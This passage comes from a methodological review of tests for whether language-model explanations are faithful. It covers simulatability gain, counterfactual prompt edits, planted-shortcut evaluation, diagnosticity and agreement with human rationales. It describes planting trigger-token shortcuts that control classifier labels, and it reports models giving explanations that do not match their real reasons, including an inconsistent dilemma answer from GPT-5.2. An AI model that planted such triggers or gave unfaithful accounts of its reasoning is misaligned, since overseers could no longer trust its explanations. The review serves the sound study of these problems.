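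The test itself caused part of the problem in medicine. GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% for news, and only 52 of its 90 new health questions were simulatable, compared with 74 of 76 news articles. The researchers still blame the models for the low precision, because outputs written with the explanation in view matched it perfectly. That shows the models could have followed the explanation, but not that doing so was always sensible. For example, the researchers note that a patient with chest pain should get different advice if he adds that he has started taking a caffeine supplement.

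The good results for news also call for caution. The prompt told the models to keep their explanations abstract and to leave out the article's topic. A reader hardly needs an explanation to predict that a news summary will mention the key event, and most other models would do the same. The study did not test readers without the explanation, so it cannot show how much the explanation added to what readers already knew.

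### How much of the prediction gap explanations close

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that comparison. A second model, the predictor, sees a question, the explained model's answer and a slightly different question. It predicts the answer to the new question once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is its accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

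$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

The gain is the net share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove. For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictor's accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%, which is 9.55 of a possible 27.50 points, or a gain of 34.7%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain means that the explanations made prediction worse.

The study was partly a response to the decline of an older test, which planted a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned using it. In a post about the work, Mayne and colleagues say that newer models ignore such hints so reliably that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a model ignores the hint, the test provides no evidence about the quality of its explanations.

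Mayne and colleagues took their questions from seven datasets, including patient records, employee records and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each question had two possible answers. For most of the datasets, the changed question was another real record that differed in at most two features, such as a patient of the same sex with the same symptoms but a different age. Using real records avoids the medically impossible patients that automatic editing can create. Mayne and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs from each dataset and tested 18 models with five predictors. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the predictors.

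| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

All 18 models had a positive gain, and these two Qwen and Gemma models had the lowest and the highest. The gain rose steadily with size among the Qwen models, but the large commercial models did no better than Gemma 3 4B. Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall from a 100% gain. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%, but the measured gain was 35.6%.

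The gain varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for diabetes records but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, meaning its explanations made the predictors worse. Across the ten models with figures listed in the paper, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations left all five predictors wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it avoided taking active measures, but it swerved into the men when the sexes were reversed.

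The size of the gain also depends on which model is predicting. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest predictor, improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalised gain of about 23%. Qwen 3 32B, the weakest, improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalised gain of 34%. A stronger predictor can work out more from the question and answer alone, so a reported gain means little unless the predictor is named.

### A gain without the cause

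An explanation could improve prediction without stating why the model gave its answer. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in most patients and explains one diagnosis with "I prefer to err on the side of caution". From this general fact about the model, a predictor would learn to expect the same diagnosis for similar patients and would often be right. But the deciding detail for this patient may have been his chest pain, which the explanation never mentions.

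The design removes one source of such facts by showing the predictor the model's original answer both times. Mayne and colleagues showed why this matters by hiding the original question and answer from the baseline predictor. Among the Qwen models, the 0.6B version then had the largest gain, although it had the smallest in the main test. That model gives nearly the same answer to every question in a dataset, so seeing one answer already helps a lot in predicting the others.

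Explanations also make predictors less likely to predict a change when the answer stays the same. Qwen 3 32B made this error in 38.8% of such cases without an explanation and 20.4% with one. Mayne and colleagues see this as a benefit because it makes accuracy with explanations a better estimate of faithfulness. But any text that made the original answer sound firm might have the same effect, even if it did not give the model's real reasons.

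To test for this, their main control replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. To avoid bias, they excluded predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation. The table covers the top three models in each family.

| Explained models | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations | Difference in points |
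|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations worked better in every family, and the differences were statistically reliable. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. They argue that the models are not merely copying from their hidden reasoning, because the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3, which produces none, and persisted when they turned reasoning off in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

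The same table also supports a much less favorable reading. An explanation written by another model, with no knowledge of the model it was explaining, produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the gain therefore comes from reasons that any capable model would give for that answer. Those reasons may still be true of the explained model, since models trained on similar data may well arrive at answers in similar ways. But only the remaining two to four points are evidence that a model has described something specific to itself.

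Even those points might not come from introspection. In their post, Mayne and colleagues accept that models may have learned facts about themselves during training. The swap cannot rule this out, because it changes the model and keeps the question. A more direct test would keep the model but use its explanation for a different patient who got the same diagnosis. If "I prefer to err on the side of caution" helped just as much when it came from the other patient's explanation, the gain would come from a general fact about the model.

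### Explanations of behaviour found in real conversations

Hints and patient records are narrow settings in which the evaluator chooses the possible causes in advance. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) introduced CHIVE, a system that starts from odd behaviour in real user conversations. The target model answers each prompt 30 times, and an investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour in the answers. To find the cause, the investigating model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs after each edit.

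For example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). It got the range of the function's results wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 responses. The investigator concluded that Gemma had relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results and don't assume that the investigator's explanations are correct, because many are probably incomplete. A predictor reads the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counts as effective if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed the rate by at most 15.

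Using only the conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 reached an AUROC of 0.814 on 1,294 such claims about Gemma. Giving it tools that read Gemma's activations did not help. The AUROC was 0.812 with sparse autoencoders, 0.810 with a model trained to answer questions about activations, and 0.808 with a model that describes activations in ordinary language. The researchers checked 479 effective edits, and these descriptions directly attributed the behaviour to the edited feature in only 3 of them.

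These tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers deliberately trained a strange behaviour into a model. In a comment on the accompanying post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (2026), one of the researchers calls the new test fair but not the best case for the tools. He expects them to be more useful for questions that editing the prompt cannot answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it knew it was being tested. The post recommends treating causal claims based on such tools only as suggestive evidence.

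Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the results of these experiments. Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model became far better at predicting whether an edit would change their own behaviour, but neither clearly beat Opus 4.8, which had only read the same conversation. To test whether a model knows things about itself that other models can't learn, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

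This conflicts with the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, although the two studies measured different things. Mayne and colleagues compared free-form explanations from models as released, while Karvonen and colleagues compared yes-or-no predictions from small models after training. They suggest that the effect may be fragile or may appear only with more training data.

Training models to write full explanations worked less well than training them to predict. The larger Qwen model's accuracy at recognising when a planted hint had changed its answer rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but the 8B model did not improve. When other models used the trained models' explanations to predict the effects of edits, weak predictors improved but strong ones got worse. The explanations contained confident claims about specific edits that were often wrong.

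## How well the faithfulness tests detect unfaithful explanations

One faithfulness measure can rank an explanation best while another ranks the same explanation worst. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compared four attributions for the film-review sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked the leave-one-out attribution first and LIME's last. A second measure, which counts how many top-ranked words an evaluator must delete to change the prediction, ranked LIME's first and leave-one-out's last.

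Nobody could say which faithfulness measure was right, because nobody knew what had caused the model's prediction. Researchers have found two ways to test the measures despite this problem. They can train a model so that they know what determines its output, or they can construct pairs of explanations in which one is less faithful than the other and count how often a measure gives the less faithful one the lower score.

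### Planting a known cause

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) taught classifiers a shortcut, a simple rule that predicts the label without any understanding of the text. In the simplest version, they added two new tokens, #0 and #1, to the model's vocabulary. They copied random texts from a real dataset, inserted one of the tokens at a random position in each copy, and set the copy's label to 0 or 1 to match the token, regardless of the text's content. The copies made the training set 20% larger. The original texts kept their labels, so the model still had to learn the real task.

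Two harder versions use a pair of tokens. In one, #0 or #1 determines the label only if a special context token also appears. In the other, both #0 and #1 appear, and the label depends on which comes first. Bastings and colleagues also inserted single tokens from these pairs into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model would not treat every text with a strange token as artificial.

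Two checks confirm that the model uses the shortcut. On new texts that all contain it, the model should be right almost every time. A second model, trained only on the original data, should do no better than chance on the same texts, because nothing else in them predicts the label. Models trained with the shortcut were right at least 99.7% of the time, and models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time.

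The evaluator can now score an attribution against a known answer. If the shortcut has k tokens, precision is the share of the k highest-scored tokens that belong to it, averaged over the set of test texts D:

$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{shortcut}(x)|}{k}.$$

A second score, the mean rank, measures how far down the list a reader must go to find the whole shortcut. If an attribution ranks one token of a two-token shortcut first and the other ninth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 9.

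The table shows precision on short film-review sentences for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence.

| Attribution method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of the entries | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
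| Integrated Gradients, unknown-word or mask baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 perturbations | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Multiplying the gradient by the input works very well for the LSTM and badly for BERT. Results also depend on how the gradient, which has one entry for each entry in the token's vector, is reduced to a single score. For BERT, taking the length of the gradient finds the planted token almost every time, while averaging its entries finds it less than half the time.

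Bastings and colleagues evaluated attribution methods but did not test faithfulness measures. To test a measure such as comprehensiveness, they would have had to compute it for the same attributions and check whether the methods with high precision also had high comprehensiveness.

Most of the protocol would carry over to text generators. A developer could fine-tune a model to end its answer with a fixed phrase whenever a rare token appears in the prompt, then check that the phrase almost never appears without the token. But the developer would know the cause of only that phrase, not the rest of the answer. The first word of the phrase also helps to produce the second, so the cleanest test would score attributions for the first word alone.

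If the best method for an LSTM is among the worst for BERT, neither ranking is strong evidence of how the methods would rank on a current generator. Planted causes may also be easier to find than natural ones, as they were for the activation-reading tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested.

### Comparing real explanations with random ones

Chan and colleagues took the second approach and called their score diagnosticity. It is the probability that a measure F gives the higher score to the more faithful of two explanations, u and v:

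$$D(F) = P\big(F(u) > F(v) \mid u \text{ is more faithful than } v\big).$$

Chan and colleagues tested faithfulness measures on pairs of explanations, one from a real attribution method and the other a list of random numbers. A measure orders a pair correctly if it rates the real explanation as more faithful, and its score is the share of pairs it orders correctly. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset, using BERT and a smaller network on film reviews and news articles. For BERT, comprehensiveness ordered 77% of the pairs correctly and sufficiency 74%, the best results among six measures.

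All this assumes that a real attribution is more faithful than a random one. This is reasonable on average, because only the real one is computed from the model, but it may not hold for every pair. Chan and colleagues prove that if each pair is correctly labelled with a probability above 1 − ε, the error in diagnosticity is less than ε. They assume that ε is small but do not measure it. If the random attribution were more faithful in 20% of pairs, a perfect measure would score only 80%.

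The planted shortcuts give reason to doubt that Chan and colleagues' real attributions are always more faithful than random ones. One of the six methods behind the real attributions averages the entries of the gradient, which did badly for BERT in the table above. On a dataset of toxic comments, this method ranked the single planted token between 43rd and 48th on average, depending on the settings, so random numbers would sometimes rank it higher.

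The pairs also favour some measures. Comprehensiveness has a built-in advantage on pairs that include leave-one-out, another of the six methods, because both rely on the same kind of fall in probability. Separating a real method from noise is also easy. Most people who use a faithfulness measure want to choose between two real methods, which are likely to differ much less.

### How ties lower the score

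In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) used diagnosticity to test their soft measures, which mask each token in proportion to its attribution score. On four classification datasets, they paired random scores with scores from five attribution methods based on attention or gradients.

| Measure | Ordinary version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
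| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions did better on most datasets, except that soft comprehensiveness did slightly worse on a reading-comprehension dataset and soft sufficiency did clearly worse on news topics. Three of the four averages are below 0.5, which isn't necessarily worse than chance because these measures can produce ties.

The formula for diagnosticity counts a tie as a failure, because F(u) is then not greater than F(v). If a share t of the pairs are tied and the measure orders the rest at random, it will score

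$$D_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - t}{2}.$$

Chance is 0.5 with no ties and 0.35 with 30% ties. Zhao and Aletras set any negative change in probability to zero, so two explanations tie on comprehensiveness if removing the chosen words never lowers the probability for either. They do not report how often this happened, so readers cannot tell from the averages whether 0.394 is better or worse than chance.

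Counting ties as failures can be misleading, as an extreme case from Chan and colleagues shows. One of their measures deletes the word an explanation ranks highest and records only whether the prediction changes. Its diagnosticity for BERT was 8%, mainly because deleting one word rarely changes a prediction, so both explanations usually score zero. The measure detects very little, but the other 92% of cases are mostly ties, not cases where the wrong explanation scored higher. Giving half a point for each tie would set the chance level at 0.5, and reporting the tie rate separately would show how often the measure failed to separate the two explanations.

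Ties may also help explain why the two studies disagree so much. For BERT on film-review sentences, comprehensiveness had a diagnosticity of 75% in Chan and colleagues' test and 41% in Zhao and Aletras's. Chan and colleagues did not set negative changes to zero, and their real attributions included LIME and leave-one-out, which work by removing words. Diagnosticity therefore depends heavily on the pairs and the scoring rule, so figures from different studies cannot be compared directly.

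The soft measures also lacked Huang and Chan's later correction for how much text is kept, so some comparisons may have been determined by the overall size of the scores rather than their order.

### Editing what the model knows

Random words cannot replace a written explanation the way random numbers can replace an attribution, because the text would not be believable. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead edit the model's knowledge so that they know which of two sensible explanations is faithful. They call this approach causal diagnosticity.

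Suppose the question is "Is Paris the capital of France?" One edited copy of a model believes that the capital is Berlin, and another believes that it is London. Both should answer "No". The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" should be faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. If M is the first copy, uᵢ the explanation that matches its edit and vᵢ the one that matches the other copy, the score over N questions is

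$$D(F) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[F_M(u_i) > F_M(v_i)\big].$$

Zaman and Srivastava built four tasks in this way:

- Fact checking asks questions such as "Is Rihanna a singer?" after one copy has learned that she is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer.
- Analogy asks the model to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to". In one copy, Paris is still a capital. In the other, it is only a city in France, which is enough for the same answer.
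- Object counting asks, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. If an edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture, the answer is still two.
- Multi-hop reasoning uses 200 questions that need several facts. GPT-4o changed one fact in two different ways without changing the answer.

In the main experiment, the edits were new facts placed in the prompt. The researchers supplied the explanations instead of letting the model generate them, so that each one would mention the edited fact.

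Three of the seven measures tested resemble tests of written explanations described earlier: CC-SHAP, inserting a random word, and simulatability. The other four alter the reasoning that the model reads before it answers. Early answering cuts off a third of the text, filler tokens replace it with dots, adding mistakes swaps a word for its opposite, and paraphrasing rewords it. If the explanation is faithful, the answer's probability should change a lot under the first three of these edits and very little under paraphrasing.

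Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen-2.5-7B, then for Gemma-2-9B. CC-SHAP appears twice because it works on explanations written before or after the answer.

| Measure | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
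| Word insertion | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
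| CC-SHAP, before the answer | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable measure, but only five of its eight results were significantly above 0.5, and none was above 0.61. No measure was significantly above 0.5 on multi-hop reasoning.

The scores near zero almost certainly come from ties. Neither of the two ready-made explanations is likely to contain a randomly inserted word, so both pass or both fail the word-insertion test. The version of simulatability used here measures whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer to the same question. Both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so they usually help equally. Because the design leaves these two measures almost no difference to detect, the scores are little evidence of how they perform in ordinary use.

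Zaman and Srivastava also compared two versions of the measures that damage the reasoning. One version records only whether the answer changed, and the other records the change in probability. On fact checking with Qwen, the score for filler tokens rose from 0.008 with the first version to 0.824 with the second. They conclude that continuous scores are better at detecting unfaithful explanations. They are probably right, since a measure that nearly always ties is of little use, but much of the increase must come from how the formula treats ties.

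### Whether the edits work

Causal diagnosticity is reliable only if the edits to the model work as intended. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by comparing how easily the edited model predicted each explanation, since the faithful one should be easier to predict. This was true for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs. In the analogy task, the supposedly faithful explanation may therefore often be the unfaithful one, which makes the high scores for CC-SHAP on Gemma (0.898 and 0.939) hard to interpret.

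Even the fact-checking result is weaker than it seems. When the prompt states that Rihanna is a researcher, an explanation that repeats those words is easy to predict, whether or not the model used the fact to answer.

Leaving the new fact in the prompt may also distort the scores. On object counting, a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored 0.084 with filler tokens and 0.936 with paraphrasing. On a continuous measure, 0.084 suggests that the filler-token test nearly always rated the unfaithful explanation as more faithful. One possible reason is that a faithful explanation repeats what the prompt contains, so the model loses no information when dots replace it. This would be the same redundancy that hides influences in removal tests. An unfaithful explanation contradicts the prompt and may change the model's answer, so replacing it has a larger effect.

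Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks with MEMIT, a method that edits facts in the model's weights. On fact checking with Qwen, the score of the filler-tokens test fell from 0.824 to 0.459, and that of the early-answering test fell from 0.752 to 0.484. Both scores were also close to 0.5 when the model generated its own explanations. The two best fact-checking results therefore depend on one model, one kind of edit and one kind of explanation.

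The researchers are more reassured, because the fact-checking scores under the two kinds of edit have a correlation of 0.91. But nearly all of that correlation comes from simulatability and word insertion, which score close to zero under both kinds of edit. Without them, the correlation between the published scores is about −0.4.

### When two measures disagree

Researchers can also compare measures with each other, without knowing which explanations are faithful. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, August 2026) applied two measures to explanations that four language models had written for their own answers. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the measures disagreed about whether an explanation was faithful in 48% of cases on average, ranging from 36% for Mistral-7B to 54% for Llama-3.3-70B. The average over six datasets was 50%.

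One measure is the faithfulness score from LExT, Shailya and colleagues' 2025 framework. It averages three results: whether the explanation contains enough information to answer questions derived from it, whether the model changes its answer when the explanation is rewritten to support a different answer, and whether the model detects that information is missing when key words are removed. The other is a self-consistency check adapted from Madsen, Chandar and Reddy's 2024 work. The model edits its explanation as little as possible to support a different answer, and the explanation passes if the model then switches to that answer.

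The disagreement is more striking because the two measures overlap: both include a rewritten explanation. However, the rate of disagreement also depends on the cut-off that Dhaini and colleagues chose. LExT gives a score between 0 and 1, so they counted an explanation as faithful if its score reached the 75th percentile for its model and dataset. About a quarter of the explanations should pass this cut-off. But at least 42% passed for Llama-3.3-70B on ECQA, since 131 of 310 explanations passed LExT and failed the other check. This is probably because many explanations had exactly the cut-off score.

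Two measures can have a high disagreement rate simply because one is stricter. If one passes 30% of explanations and the other 75%, they must disagree on at least 45%, even if they would rank every explanation in the same order. Comparing the LExT scores of explanations that passed the self-consistency check with those that failed would show whether the measures really conflict or differ only in strictness.

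The choice of test still mattered when Dhaini and colleagues used explanations as worked examples in prompts and measured accuracy on school mathematics problems. Compared with randomly chosen examples, those with the highest LExT scores lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 6 points, while those chosen by the self-consistency check lowered it by 41. The example questions changed along with the explanations, so faithfulness may not be the reason. They advise against treating either score as the truth and suggest reporting the disagreement between the two as measurement uncertainty.

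## Agreement between explanations and human judgement

When two faithfulness tests conflict, an obvious alternative is to ask people which explanation looks right. Human alignment covers three different measurements: how much an explanation overlaps with the words annotators marked, whether it ranks a word that ought to matter highly, and how people rate finished explanations or choose between them. An explanation can do well on one measurement and badly on another, because people have to solve the task to mark words but only need an opinion of an explanation to rate it.

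### Overlap with the words people marked

Precision is the share of the explanation's words that the annotators also marked. Recall is the share of the annotators' words that the explanation found. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that a model must label as entailment, contradiction or neutral. One sentence describes five children playing soccer, and the other describes ten children playing. The annotators marked "Five" and "ten" as the reason for the label "contradiction". Mistral-7B listed "Five children" and "ten children". Two of its four words match, so its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. GPT-4 Turbo listed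 "children" and "ten", which gives 0.5 on all three measures. Llama-3-8B listed "children" and "playing" and scored zero.

That F1 score of zero doesn't show whether Llama's explanations were poor or whether Llama didn't use the numbers and its explanations accurately reflected this.

F1 also depends on how much the annotators mark. If they mark 10 words of a 20-word text and a method picks 10 at random, its expected F1 is 0.5. If they mark two words and the method picks two, it is 0.1. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, therefore prefer Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

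$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here p_o is the share of words on which the method and the annotators agree, including words that neither marked, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Random picks have an expected kappa of 0 in both examples above.

### Prompted explanations against attributions

Fayyaz and colleagues compared two ways of finding the important words: prompting a model to list them, and calculating attributions from its attention weights and gradients. The tasks were e-SNLI, the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and MedicalBios, which asks for the occupation of a person described in a short biography. They then fine-tuned the three open models on each task and repeated the comparison.

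The table gives F1 as a percentage, before and after fine-tuning. Input×Gradient is one of three attribution methods in the study. Each method was meant to select the same number of words as the annotators had marked.

| Model and method | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 40.1 / 35.3 | 26.2 / 26.5 | 44.1 / 45.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Input×Gradient | 40.5 / 42.7 | 36.4 / 39.2 | 40.1 / 45.4 |
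| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 45.7 / 44.3 | 20.9 / 20.4 | 49.8 / 50.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, Input×Gradient | 35.4 / 46.4 | 31.0 / 38.1 | 37.8 / 35.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 43.1 / 30.0 | 28.8 / 32.6 | 60.0 / 59.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, Input×Gradient | 44.6 / 49.2 | 35.3 / 36.3 | 45.6 / 46.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 52.5 | 43.2 | 60.8 |
| Random words | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attributions agree with people better than prompted lists do in most cases, especially after fine-tuning. Input×Gradient beats prompting in seven of nine comparisons after fine-tuning and five of nine before it, but those five wins are weak. Two are by less than two points, and the other three are on FEVER, where Input×Gradient scores within three points of random words. On MedicalBios, the only task the models could already do well before fine-tuning, prompting beats Input×Gradient in all three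 comparisons, by 4 to 14 points.

With prompting, all three open models score worse than random on FEVER, which is odd. This may be partly because models don't always follow the instruction. Fayyaz and colleagues note that the models sometimes list the wrong number of words, or words that are not in the text.

Another problem with the figures for the untuned models is that the researchers, to allow comparison with annotators, asked for reasons for the correct label whatever the model had predicted. On e-SNLI, the untuned models were right only 31% to 38% of the time, about as often as a guess among three labels, so they were mostly justifying answers they would not have given.

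An explanation can agree with human judgement even when the words it highlights have no effect on the model's output. On e-SNLI, the best attribution method for an untuned Mistral-7B had an F1 of 46.5 against human annotations, compared with 26.5 for random words. Yet the model's label never changed when the researchers masked every word in the sentences.

Fine-tuning made the models' predictions depend on the text. The table shows the surprising results of a removal test on the fine-tuned models. The test measured how often masking different sets of words changed the predicted label on e-SNLI.

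| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted list | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| Input×Gradient | 41% | 46% | 46% |
| Words the annotators marked | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Random words | 27% | 27% | 28% |

In seven of the nine combinations of model and task, the words the annotators marked changed more labels than the words any explanation method chose, and in one they tied with the best method. The annotators had marked words to justify the correct label, not to explain any of these models. A method that copied their marks would therefore have come top of this faithfulness test without examining the model.

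This probably happens because masking "Five" or "ten" removes the contradiction, so a model that has learned the task should change its answer. The words people mark are a decent guess at what matters to a competent model on ordinary examples, but a much worse one when the model has learned a shortcut, which is when people most need an explanation.

### Longer texts and other languages

Brandl and Eberle compared the words that models listed as important with the words that people marked, in English, Danish and Italian. The current version of their study uses Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. On short film-review sentences in English, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, which by convention counts as moderate agreement. Most of the Danish and Italian results were similar, but Mistral's kappa was only 0.32 in Danish and 0.31 in Italian, and Gemma's was 0.33 in Danish.

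Agreement was lower on news articles about forced labour, which averaged 945 tokens, than on the film reviews, which averaged 21. It also depended on the category the model had to detect. Kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.48 for excessive overtime, which has telltale words such as "hours" and "day", but only from 0.12 to 0.17 for abuse of vulnerability, a much vaguer category.

The lowest scores overall came from a task that asked whether Wikipedia statements support or refute claims about the climate. Gemma reached 0.24 and the other models 0.12 to 0.18. But the three annotators' average kappa with one another was only 0.36. For one claim, that the polar bear population has been growing, they had to judge evidence about particular years although the claim named no period or place. Gemma's 0.24 looks fairly good compared with 0.36, though poor compared with a perfect score of 1, so a study that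 reports agreement with people should also report agreement between people.

Brandl and Eberle also ran a removal test, and their result seems to contradict that of Fayyaz and colleagues. Masking the words that a model had listed lowered its confidence faster than masking the words that attribution methods ranked highest. However, the models' lists had no order, so the researchers sorted the words in each list by how much masking them lowered the model's confidence, while the attribution methods' words kept their original ranking. This gave the lists a large advantage. When the researchers masked the listed words in random order, confidence fell much less at first.

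Some of the attributions' top scores went to formatting, such as the special token that marks the start of a text. Annotators never mark such a token, so if the model does depend on it, a faithful attribution will agree less with their judgement.

### Finding the word that people expect to matter

An evaluator who knows beforehand which word is important doesn't need people to mark the important words. Amara and colleagues tried this with GenderBias, a set of 240 prompts designed to produce stereotyped answers. Each prompt is a neutral instruction followed by "You are a woman." or "You are a man." They measured how highly each explanation method ranked "woman" or "man". ConceptX, their method for scoring content words, ranked the gender word first or second in over 50% of cases on each of three models. TokenSHAP, which scores every token, did so in fewer than 10%.

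Part of that gap comes from the number of words being ranked. If a prompt has 20 tokens and 6 of them are content words, a random ranking puts the gender word in the top two 10% of the time among all the tokens and 33% of the time among only the content words. The study's random baseline scores all tokens, so it doesn't show how well a random ranking of content words would have done.

One version of ConceptX also strongly favours the gender word, because it scores similarity to the word "woman" or "man" itself. This version ranked the gender word first nearly twice as often as the version that scores similarity to the model's original response. It may be useful to an auditor who already suspects gender bias, but its result is weak evidence that the method can discover the bias without such a target.

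More importantly, the gender word may not be a known cause. Amara and colleagues call it the known ground truth, but they acknowledge that the responses may not be strongly biased. In their planted-shortcut experiments, Bastings and colleagues trained the model so that the special token decided the label and checked that it did, whereas Amara and colleagues added a word that they expected to matter. If a model gives a man and a woman the same recipe, a faithful method should rank the gender word low, but this test would give that method a lower score.

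Their reading of the results shows the difficulty. When TokenSHAP ranks the gender word low, they count it as a failure of the method, but when ConceptX gives the word less importance in GPT-4o mini than in the other models, they take it as a sign that GPT-4o mini is less biased. Either reading could be right, but the ranks alone can't establish both. Swapping "man" and "woman" in each prompt and comparing the responses would help. On prompts where the swap changes the answer by more than random variation does, the gender word is a real cause, and the test measures faithfulness. On the rest, it measures only whether a method's rankings match the evaluator's expectations.

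### What people prefer

Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company to compare explanations, and analysed the answers of 88. Each part of the survey showed a participant one of ten news articles from XSUM, DistilBART's summary of it, and copies of the article with the important passages highlighted. For each pair of highlighted copies, participants chose the copy that better explained how the model had produced the summary (perceived fidelity) and the copy they preferred.

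One comparison was between attributions calculated with BERTScore and with log-probability. Participants made it twice, once for each of two attribution algorithms.

| Participants' choice | Fidelity, C-LIME | Fidelity, L-SHAP | Preference, C-LIME | Preference, L-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 54.5% | 60.2% | 62.5% | 64.8% |
| Log-probability | 35.2% | 34.1% | 29.5% | 31.8% |
| Identical | 10.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.4% |

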